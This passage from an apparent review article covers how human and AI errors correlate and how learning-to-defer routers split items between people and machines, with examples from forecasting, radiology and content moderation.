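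If the human and machine errors are positively correlated, the residual may be misleading. A machine estimate that is higher than expected could contain more of the same error the person made. In that case the person should move away from the machine's estimate, but has no way of knowing this.

A guarantee is still possible if the overlap is small enough. Let *c* be the smallest covariance between *M* and the truth that the person considers possible, and *g* the largest covariance between the errors. A positive *b* guarantees a gain if and only if:

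*g* < *s* × *c*

If *c* is 0.6 and half the variance in the human's estimates is error, *g* has to be below 0.3. If only a tenth is error, *g* has to be below 0.06. The guarantee therefore allows less overlap when the human is more accurate. Byun and Wilder prove similar results for yes-or-no decisions and extend the guarantee for negatively correlated errors to some cases where the errors aren't normally distributed.

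They then measured the error correlation in two datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini (both 2025). One dataset had 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and the other had human forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments. Both are positive, so neither dataset meets the easy condition for a guarantee.

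The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how alike the forecasters are. If two people independently give every event a probability of about 50%, both will be about 50 percentage points too low when it happens and about 50 too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated. The mean squared errors that Byun and Wilder report are also strangely high, at 0.514 for the humans and 0.451 for the model. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. The forecasts may be on an unusual scale, or there may be a coding error.

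### Training and prompting for different errors

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar instead trained image classifiers to minimise the errors of the human-machine team, taking into account which items people find hard. Such a classifier can neglect items that a person will handle and concentrate on the others. In tests on galaxy images and medical slides, the teams did better than either people or machines alone. The method requires human answers to the training items and the ability to train the model. Most users of current language models can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt.

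Byun and Wilder tested several prompts meant to make the model's errors less like human errors. For example, they told the model to predict and correct human mistakes, take a contrarian view, or depart from its own first line of reasoning. The table shows two of these prompts, with the mean squared error of the combined estimate in the last column. The best estimate from the human forecasts alone had a mean squared error of 0.154 on ForecastBench and 0.00524 on the survey experiments.

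| Data | Prompt | Error correlation | Model's error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Correct human mistakes | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments | Correct human mistakes | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
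| Survey experiments | Contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation between human and model errors negative. This prompt made the model less accurate, but combining the model's forecasts with the human ones gave the best estimate, with an error 6% lower than that of the human forecasts alone. The ordinary prompt reduced the error by 3%. On ForecastBench, telling the model to correct human mistakes made its errors even more similar to people's. Prompts can change the overlap, but their effect is hard to predict and the gains so far are small.

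### Using a second model instead of a person

A second AI model is usually cheaper and faster than a person, but its errors may overlap more with the first model's. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.41 between either model and the human panels. The ceiling was 74.9% for the two models together and 78.1% to 79.1% for a model and a panel, even though the panels were slightly less accurate than either model. If the correlation between the models stayed at 0.60, Sonnet's partner would need to be about 74% accurate to match the ceiling with a 65%-accurate panel. Both models have since been superseded, and their successors may be that accurate.

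More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The agreement was higher for pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Error correlation doesn't capture this agreement, because it records only whether both models are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for both whether models are wrong together and whether they give the same wrong answer.

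Shared wrong answers are a particular problem for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Many developers now use language models as judges of other models' answers. Suppose *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ. They are then worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

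*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, and found that the share every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the pairwise correlations implied. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, almost all were answered correctly by at least one model, perhaps by guessing. If every model gets a question wrong, no router or vote can produce the right answer, but a person might still know it.

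Choosing a model from another company doesn't reliably reduce the overlap in errors. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), some of the most capable AI judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between one of these judges and an open-weight judge (a model anyone can download) was only 0.07.

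A lower correlation is useful only if the second model is also accurate enough. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and it depended more on the models' error rates than on their families.

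The gap between people and models seems larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research, and forecasters' errors can be correlated just because they face the same uncertain events. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception to the general pattern, a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, although with so few tasks the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

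## Sending each item to the person or to the machine

A team that sends each item to either a person or a machine benefits from a low correlation between their errors only if it can predict, before either has judged the item, which of them will get it right.

### The ideal rule

A router should send an item to the human if:

human's expected loss + cost of asking < machine's expected loss

The expected loss is an average over all items that look the same to the router. If every error counts as 1, it is the probability of a mistake. The penalty for asking the human puts their time into the same units. At a penalty of 0.05, the team would accept up to 5 extra errors to spare the human 100 items. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that if the human can take only a fixed number of items, the router should send them the ones where the machine's expected error exceeds the human's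 by the most.

Suppose the 100 X-rays in the running example come in three kinds that a router can tell apart:

| Kind of X-ray | Items | Machine right | Human right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 55 | 51 | Machine |
| Blurred | 20 | 15 | 10 | Machine |
| Implant in view | 20 | 15 | 19 | Human |
| **Total** | 100 | 85 | 80 | |

The ideal rule sends the human only the 20 X-rays with an implant, provided that the penalty for asking is less than 0.20, the difference between the two error rates on those X-rays. The team then gets 55 + 15 + 19 = 89 right, four more than the machine alone. Perfect selection would get 95 right, but this rule can't reach that because it treats all X-rays of the same kind alike.

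### Sending whatever the machine is unsure about

Many systems use a simpler rule and send the human the items on which the machine has low confidence. In the example, a calibrated machine would be 75% confident both on blurred X-rays and on those with implants, so a router that uses only confidence has to send both kinds or neither. If it sends both, the human reads 40 X-rays and gets 4 more of the implant ones right than the machine would, but 5 fewer of the blurred ones. The team scores 84, which is worse than the machine alone. No other threshold helps, because sending everything gives 80.

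*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a similar case. A model that detects melanoma does badly on tumours without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the model should have classified them itself despite its uncertainty.

The confidence threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Trade-off* (1970), which studied machines that may decline to answer. If declining always carries the same penalty *c*, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. For a human-machine team, *c* is the human's error rate plus the penalty for asking. Madras and colleagues prove that such rules are a special case of routing in which the human has the same expected loss on every item. If the human in the example were 80% accurate on all three kinds of X-ray, a threshold of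 80% would be ideal and the team would score 55 + 32 = 87.

Chow's rule is popular partly because it requires no records of human decisions. But it depends on the machine being less confident when it is wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that this was not true of GPT-5-mini on transcripts of possible deception.

### Predicting both parties' errors

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) estimated the human's chance of error as well as the machine's. It used photographs of the retina, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages blood vessels in the eye. The task was to decide whether a patient needed to see a specialist. The reference label was a diagnosis that several doctors agreed on after discussing the photograph.

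Raghu and colleagues used one neural network to grade the photographs. Two smaller networks then predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about a photograph, and whether the grading network would disagree with the doctors. The researchers ranked the photographs by predicted human error minus predicted machine error and gave the machine those at the top.

Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs, and the machine alone on about 4%. The best split between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Dividing the photographs by the machine's uncertainty alone, as Chow's rule does, also produced fewer errors than either the doctors or the machine, but the improvement was smaller. Chow's rule can therefore work reasonably well when the human isn't especially weak on the items that confuse the machine.

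Better routing was only part of the reason for the improvement. The total number of doctors' grades stayed the same, so every photograph that went to the machine freed a doctor to give a second opinion on another. These extra opinions probably account for much of the gain, since the doctors were less likely than the machine to make an error on only about 5% of the photographs. Raghu and colleagues also tried many splits on the evaluation photographs and reported the best, which may make the 3.5% slightly optimistic.

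Sorting the photographs by actual human and machine error rates gave much better results than sorting them by predicted rates. Raghu and colleagues conclude that predicting errors better might help more than slightly improving the diagnosis itself.

Their method also found a group of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the machine made no errors. When they sorted by the machine's uncertainty alone, the group was 35%. A hospital that considers a machine's error much worse than a doctor's might still let the machine handle these photographs, although a small evaluation set can't rule out occasional errors.

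### Training the machine and the router together

The network that graded the retina photographs learned to be accurate on all of them, including those that doctors would handle. Madras and colleagues instead trained the machine and the router together to reduce the team's errors, and called this learning to defer. Their model produces both a prediction and a probability of passing the case on. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar later adapted the approach.

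They tested it on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second classifier in the role of the human. This classifier had information that the model lacked, such as a patient's main medical condition. In one test they made this classifier unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about defendants of below-average age. The trained model then sent the classifier more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best teams were more accurate than either member alone.

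*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why training the machine separately from the rule that assigns items can fail. Suppose the items fall into two groups, the human is perfect on the larger group, and the machine can only separate "yes" from "no" with one straight line. A machine trained on all the items fits one line to both groups and may separate neither of them well. With joint training, the machine can ignore the human's group and fit the right line to the other. Across 200 simulated datasets of this type, joint training beat separate error predictors by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

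The advantage of joint training is smaller when the machine has more data to learn from. Mozannar and Sontag also tested simulated experts on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate predictors. With all 50,000 training images, the average difference was about one percentage point.

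A machine that specialises in this way may also do badly on the items it normally passes to the human, so it can't take over when, for example, a radiologist is ill. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, reduce this problem by also rewarding the machine for right answers on items that go to the human.

### The deferral loss and its surrogates

Joint training aims to minimise the deferral loss, which is the team's average loss over all items:

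*L*(*f*, *d*) = E[ (1 − *d*(*x*)) · 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *d*(*x*) · (1[*a* ≠ *y*] + *c*) ]

- *x* is everything the machine and the router can see of an item
- *y* is the reference label
- *f*(*x*) is the machine's answer and *a* is the human's
- *d*(*x*) is the router's decision: 0 to keep the item, 1 to send it to the human
- *c* is the cost of asking
- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false
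- E is the average over all items

The human may know things that are not in *x*, but the router has to decide without them. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if asking the human adds no penalty, the loss is lowest when the machine gives the most probable label and the router follows the ideal rule.

A neural network can't learn from this loss directly. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the network, each in a direction that reduces the loss. But the deferral loss counts errors, so a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions and leaves the loss the same. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function they expect to be low when the real loss is low.

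The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag propose treats "pass" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 between all the labels and "pass", and the system chooses whichever gets the largest share *q*. For a single item, the surrogate is:

−log *q*(*y*) − 1[*a* = *y*] · log *q*(pass)

The first part falls as the correct label gets a larger share. The second applies only if the human was right, and falls as "pass" gets a larger share. If the human is right on a proportion *p* of similar items, the average is lowest when the share for "pass" is *p* / (1 + *p*) and the share for each label is its probability divided by 1 + *p*.

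On the implant X-rays, *p* is 0.95 and the more likely label has a probability of 0.75. The shares are 0.49 for "pass", 0.38 for the more likely label and 0.13 for the other, so the X-ray goes to the human. On the blurred X-rays, *p* is 0.50 and the shares, in the same order, are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, so the machine labels the X-ray. Both decisions agree with the ideal rule.

Researchers call a surrogate loss consistent if minimising it perfectly also minimises the deferral loss. The loss that Madras and colleagues used isn't consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag trained a system with it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to pass an image to the simulated expert, because the machine's loss on the training images fell to zero while the expert's loss stayed the same.

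### Limited models and hard problems

Consistency is a guarantee about models that can represent any function and are trained on unlimited data. Mozannar and colleagues tested simpler models on data they created so that a linear classifier and a linear router (each with a single straight boundary) could together avoid every error. The earlier methods they tried, including consistent ones, all failed to find a nearly perfect pair.

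In the surrogate from Mozannar and Sontag, the term −log *q*(*y*) penalises the machine for not learning an item even if the human is going to handle it. Mozannar and colleagues replace the two terms with one, which they also multiply by a constant:

−log( *q*(*y*) + 1[*a* = *y*] · *q*(pass) )

If the human is right, a large share for either the correct label or "pass" is now enough, so the machine can ignore items it will pass on. If the available models include a perfect pair, minimising this loss provably finds one, a property called realizable consistency. It remained unclear whether the loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense, but *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses with both properties.

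Finding the minimum can be computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even if a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP = RP. If NP equalled RP, a huge range of problems would have fast randomised solutions, which computer scientists believe they don't. The corresponding problem without a human in the team is easy, because standard methods quickly find a perfect linear classifier if one exists.

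The proof uses a human who answers "no" to everything. The team labels an item "yes" only if the router sends it to the classifier and the classifier labels it "yes". Making no errors therefore requires finding two straight boundaries such that the "yes" items are exactly those on the "yes" side of both. Earlier work had shown that this problem is hard even for an algorithm that only needs to do slightly better than guessing.

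This result covers the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Mozannar and colleagues developed an exact method that works for moderately large datasets. In a test with 1,000 noisy training items, where the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for their new surrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method. On data without noise, ordinary training with the new surrogate led to almost no errors.

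Related design problems are also computationally hard. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) proves that finding the best machine for a person to hand decisions to is NP-hard in general. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves the same about choosing the best shortlist of answers to show a person, which is a form of advising.

### Several experts

When there are several experts, such as the radiologists in a hospital, the ideal rule compares the machine with the expert most likely to be right about the item, after accounting for the cost of consulting each one. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate to this case by adding a separate "pass" option for each expert.

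The extended surrogate is consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a perfect combination of simple models when one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) provide losses with this guarantee. For one of these losses, they also prove that when models from a limited class come close to the lowest surrogate loss that class can achieve, the team comes close to the lowest deferral loss the class can achieve, apart from a correction term. They have similar results for the case where the machine is already trained and only the router has to learn. These results need fewer assumptions with one machine and one human than with a larger group.

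Even a consistent loss can train badly when there are many experts, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026). The extended surrogate adds a term for every expert who was right. With ten experts, an item that all of them get right has 11 times as much weight in training as one they all get wrong. Training therefore concentrates on the items where the machine is least needed. One earlier remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest score, but this lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. A specialist whose score starts slightly lower may never receive the rare items that only they can handle.

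Their solution is to estimate each expert's chance of being right separately from the other experts' chances and from the label probabilities. This is close to the two error predictors Raghu and colleagues used, except that all the estimates can now share most of one network and train together. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the new loss did better than the extended surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

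### Choosing what the expert sees

Sometimes the system can also decide what information to give the expert. A fraud investigator might benefit from extra transaction details that wouldn't help a colleague, and those details may cost money to obtain. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues train a system to choose the expert and the information together in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

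They show that an obvious approach, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose the expected costs are as follows:

| | Without extra information | With extra information | Score under the product loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expert B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best choice is expert A without extra information, at a cost of 0.10. But one version of the product loss gives each expert a score of 2√(*uv*), where *u* and *v* are the costs of that expert's two options, and the expert with the lower score is chosen. That is expert B, because expert A's score is raised by the high cost of an option nobody would use.

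Their alternative starts from one reference expert who works without extra information. For every other combination of expert and information, the method estimates one error rate for items the reference expert gets right and another for items the reference expert gets wrong. If the reference expert is wrong on 20% of items, and some combination is wrong on 10% of the items the reference expert gets right and 60% of those the reference expert gets wrong, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Training items without the extra information still help train the estimate for the reference expert. However, the method needs every expert's unaided answer to every training item, which is cheap if the experts are AI models and expensive if they are people.

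### Too few human answers

All these methods except Chow's rule learn from items that have both a reference label and a human answer. The router learns who to trust largely from the human's mistakes, but an expert who is 95% accurate makes only about 50 mistakes in a thousand answers.

One remedy is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a model on 5,000 of these images to predict when a typical annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions for the 50,000 images without human answers. The resulting team was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone. Using separate error predictors gave only 95.1%, but the annotator handled about a fifth of the images with that method, compared with nearly half in the more accurate team.

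*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) applies the same idea to experts the router has not encountered before, using as few as two labelled examples per category for each known expert. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) study routing between AI models that cost different amounts to run. They note that a router can need more labelled data than the classifiers it chooses between, and they use unlabelled items, which are usually easier to get, to correct its mistakes.

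### People and items that change

Most routers treat the human as one person whose accuracy never changes. A router trained on several people's answers models an average person who may resemble none of them. An individual's accuracy also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. It also reports nine CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, though the dataset contains about half a million answers, so chance could explain some of these falls.

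Mou and colleagues let the human's expected loss in the ideal rule vary over time and trained a router to estimate it from the person's recent results. On image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, this router was more accurate than one that ignored time. But it can estimate the person's current performance only from checked answers to items it sent them. If it stops sending items to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered after lunch. In radiology, a reliable check may also come long after the shift.

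Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, let the items, the available experts and the experts' accuracy change over time. After each decision, their system learns only whether the answer it used was right. To learn about the alternatives, it occasionally picks at random from all the available experts and possible answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed linear rule. But a hospital that used it would sometimes give a patient a random diagnosis. A safer version might explore only by sending extra cases to qualified people, but it would learn less about the machine.

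Every router that relies on past records has trouble with new kinds of item. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces unfamiliar images, there is no record of how well the person or the machine reads them. The router may extrapolate from images that look similar but are much easier, and the machine may give wrong answers with high confidence. Sending anything unusual to the person would be a reasonable precaution, but the person may find the new images just as difficult.

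A team that routes items can also treat groups of people less equally than the person or the machine would alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets with a simulated moderator who was about equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The false-positive rates for the two groups differed by 3 percentage points for the moderator, 23 for the classifier, and 45 for a team that used separate error predictors. This can happen if the moderator mostly corrects false alarms about one of the groups.

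### Simulated experts

Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from experts who don't exist.

| Work | Data | Source of the "human" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Defendants' and patients' records | Classifiers with extra information |
| Raghu and colleagues | Retina photographs | Doctors |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Everyday images, tweets, chest X-rays | Artificial rules, except for the test on CIFAR-10H |
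| Mozannar and colleagues | Two artificial tests and five real datasets | Artificial rules in the first two, people in the other five |
| *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* | Three image datasets | Ten artificial experts |
| Mou and colleagues | Everyday images, chest X-rays, tweets | Simulations, some based on the declining accuracy of real annotators |

A typical artificial expert is perfect on the first five categories of CIFAR-10 and guesses on the other five, so the router only has to learn to recognise those categories from the image. Real people's strengths are rarely so easy to identify. With real raters, the best router that Xu and colleagues tested achieved almost none of the possible gain.

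Mozannar and colleagues' results on five real datasets are more convincing, and the teams were often more accurate than either member alone. But in the hate speech and chest X-ray datasets, the reference label was a consensus of several annotators, and the "human" was one of them chosen at random. The human therefore helped set the reference label, which makes human answers look somewhat more accurate than they are. The image classifiers in these tests were also much weaker than current models, so a person would probably correct fewer of a current model's errors.

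Even the real answers in these datasets came from people working without a router. A radiologist who receives only the X-rays a machine passes on will see harder cases than usual, and perhaps much more disease. This might make the radiologist more careful, more tired or quicker to suspect disease. Researchers can't tell which from recorded answers, so they have to route real cases to working radiologists, as trials in breast screening have done.

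## Routing when human time is scarce

A radiologist who is short of time can't read every X-ray on which they would do better than the machine, and each one they read takes time from another. The penalty for asking the human should therefore depend on how long the item takes and what else the radiologist could do in that time, rather than being fixed as it is in the ideal rule.

### Harm prevented per minute

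Suppose every error does the same harm and three items are waiting:

| Item | Human's chance of error | Machine's chance of error | Errors prevented by the human | Minutes needed | Errors prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | Any | Below 0 |

The human should take B first and A second, and leave C to the machine however much time there is. The human's advantage over the machine is larger on A, but an hour spent on items like B prevents 6 errors, compared with 3 for items like A. Ranking items by the size of the advantage, as *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* does, is right only if all items take equally long.

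If some errors do more harm than others, the ranking has to be based on harm instead of the number of errors. If an error on A did three times as much harm as an error on B, A's rate would rise to 0.15 per minute and A would come first.

The ranking can go wrong when there is time for only one or two items, though this hardly matters over a whole shift. With four minutes available, reading B first prevents 0.10 errors and leaves three minutes, which is not enough time to read A. Reading A instead would prevent 0.20 errors.

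### The price of a reviewer's minute

Suppose 40 items like B and 30 like A arrive every hour, and the only reviewer has 60 minutes. The B items take 40 minutes, which leaves time for 5 of the A items. An extra minute would go towards another A item and prevent 0.05 errors. This is the shadow price of a minute, the harm that one more minute of review would prevent. Once the price is known, a router can decide each item separately and send it to the human if:

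machine's expected harm − human's expected harm > price × minutes needed

Items exactly at the cut-off, like the A items here, go to the human only while there is time.

The threshold for sending an item to a human rises with volume. If 80 B items arrive every hour, they fill the reviewer's time, so the threshold rises to 0.10 and the machine decides every A item. With the original volume and three reviewers, there is time for all the A and B items, so the threshold falls to zero and the reviewers get every item on which they are expected to do better, as in the unconstrained rule.

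An employer who can change the number of reviewers, such as a platform hiring moderators, should compare the savings from another minute of review with the wage for that minute. At $30 an hour, a minute costs $0.50. If an error costs $20, a minute spent on A items saves $1 and a minute on B items saves $2, so both are worth reviewing. If an error costs $8, the savings are $0.40 and $0.80, so only B items are worth reviewing. A large enough wage rise would have the same effect. A change in the cost of every error doesn't affect which items a fixed staff should review, but it does affect whether to hire more reviewers.

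In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove that adjusting expected accuracy by a set amount for each person or machine also gives the best assignment when each has to handle a fixed share of the tasks. Each task goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting their set amount. The shares are measured in tasks, not minutes, so a four-minute task counts the same as a one-minute task. A person with a 10% share gets 10% of the tasks even if they beat the machine on only 5%.

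Their system estimates the prices from a running count. In their main experiments, the price of a person with a 10% share would rise by 0.45 each time they got a task and fall by 0.05, but never below zero, each time a task went elsewhere. One test paired a human annotator with an image classifier. The system made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares, but that is a weak comparison. In some of the tests, the team didn't beat its better member.

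### When the queue grows

A review may come too late to prevent any harm. In 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where people continue to see posts that are waiting for review.

At most one post arrives in each short period. The machine's only information about a post is its type, such as whether it contains a certain word. The machine decides whether to leave the post up, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post the reviewers should look at next. The chance that they finish a review in a given period depends on how many reviewers are working and on the type of post. Reviewers never make mistakes in this model, and their decision replaces the machine's. Each post also has a lifetime, after which nobody views it. Until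 then, a harmful post that stays up causes a loss in every period, and so does a harmless post that the machine has taken down.

The algorithm balances three losses:

- Idiosyncrasy loss comes from differences between posts of the same type. Even the best decision for the type is wrong for some of its posts, and without a review they stay wrong for their whole lifetime.
- Delay loss builds up while wrongly classified posts wait for a review.
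- Classification loss arises when the machine has too little data about a type and makes the wrong decision for all of it.

If the platform already knows how harmful each type is, only the first two matter. The algorithm then adds a post to the queue if:

β × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

Here *r* is the expected loss per period without a review, *ℓ* is the post's lifetime, and β is 1 divided by the square root of (number of types × longest lifetime). The longer the queue, the larger the expected loss must be for the algorithm to add a post to it. Suppose there are two types, every post has a lifetime of 10,000 periods, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 per period. If half the posts of a type are harmful, *r* is 0.5 and the algorithm adds another if no more than 35 are waiting. If 95% are harmful, the machine takes them all down and is wrong about only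 5%, so *r* is 0.05 and the algorithm adds another only if no more than 3 are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng show why a platform needs such a rule with an example in which one post arrives every period but reviewers finish only one every two periods on average. If the platform sends nothing to review, it wastes the reviewers' time. If it sends everything, the queue keeps growing until almost every post expires before review. Compared with a benchmark that has the same number of reviewers but no waiting, both policies have an average extra loss that grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Lykouris and Weng prove that under their algorithm this loss grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime, so lifetimes 100 times as long make the bound only 10 times as large. They also show that no fixed deterministic rule can guarantee slower growth.

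In a simulation where nine reviewers worked most of the time and two worked the rest, the algorithm stayed close to the benchmark. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that used the true arrival rates and staffing levels. The assumption that reviewers are always right is a serious limitation, though, because it might lead the algorithm to send them items like C.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar queue for questions to a language model. The ideal policy sends a question to an expert if the expected penalty for a wrong answer is greater than the combined penalties for the review and for the delay it causes to later questions. As the queue grows, the policy sends only the less reliable answers. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the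 expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. With these values, the ideal policy never sends an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even if the expert is idle.

### Errors that nobody checks

A router needs an estimate of how often the machine is wrong, but people check only the items the router sends them. This is called the selective-labels problem. If the machine is confidently wrong about some kind of item, the router leaves those items to the machine, so nobody checks them and the errors are never recorded.

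Saketos and colleagues tested two small models that Alibaba released in 2025, having each model answer every medical exam question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%. A router that treats full agreement as certainty would never send these answers to an expert. On the medical questions, routers that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best router that learned from expert reviews.

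Learning from reviews can fail too. If the first five reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, their average accuracy is 100%. A router that relies on this average may stop sending such answers to the expert, which leaves any overestimate uncorrected. Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower estimate. For a run of 100,000 questions, their formula gives only 6% after five right answers out of five, and it takes 39 in a row to exceed 69%. This prevents early overestimates, but the reviews still stop once the estimate is high enough. If an update later makes the model worse at these questions, the router gets no evidence of the change.

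Lykouris and Weng describe a case in which even generous estimates of the value of a review don't help. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos on a platform are harmful, but the videos have much shorter lifetimes. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers spend all their time on it. With high probability nobody ever reviews a video, and the machine leaves all the videos up because it has no evidence against them. Their solution is a priority slot for one post at a time, from a type the machine can't yet classify with confidence. The average loss from having to learn about the types then shrinks towards zero over time. But the slot doesn't cover types the machine already classifies with confidence.

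A platform can audit the machine's decisions by sending reviewers a small random sample of all the items the machine would otherwise decide alone, including those on which it is most confident. Suppose the machine decides 100,000 items, and reviewers audit 1,000 of them and find 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which suggests roughly 2,000 errors in total.

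If each audit takes a minute, and a minute spent elsewhere would prevent 0.05 errors, then 1,000 audits take time that could have prevented 50 errors. The audits correct 20 errors, so getting the information means letting through 30 more errors overall. Rare errors take more audits to find. If an error affects one item in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A platform can save time by auditing risky items more often, as long as it corrects for this in the estimate. For example, an audited item that had a 1% chance of selection should count as 100 items.

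Audits can also mislead when reviewers make mistakes. On yes-or-no items like C, the machine is wrong 15% of the time and the reviewer 20%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 29% of items, so an audit that trusts the reviewer would report almost twice the machine's true error rate. A panel or a specialist would provide better labels but take more time.

### The cost of learning whom to trust

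Collecting the data to train a router also takes experts' time. Methods for several experts usually require every expert's answer to every training item, so ten experts and 5,000 items mean 50,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks at most one expert about each item.

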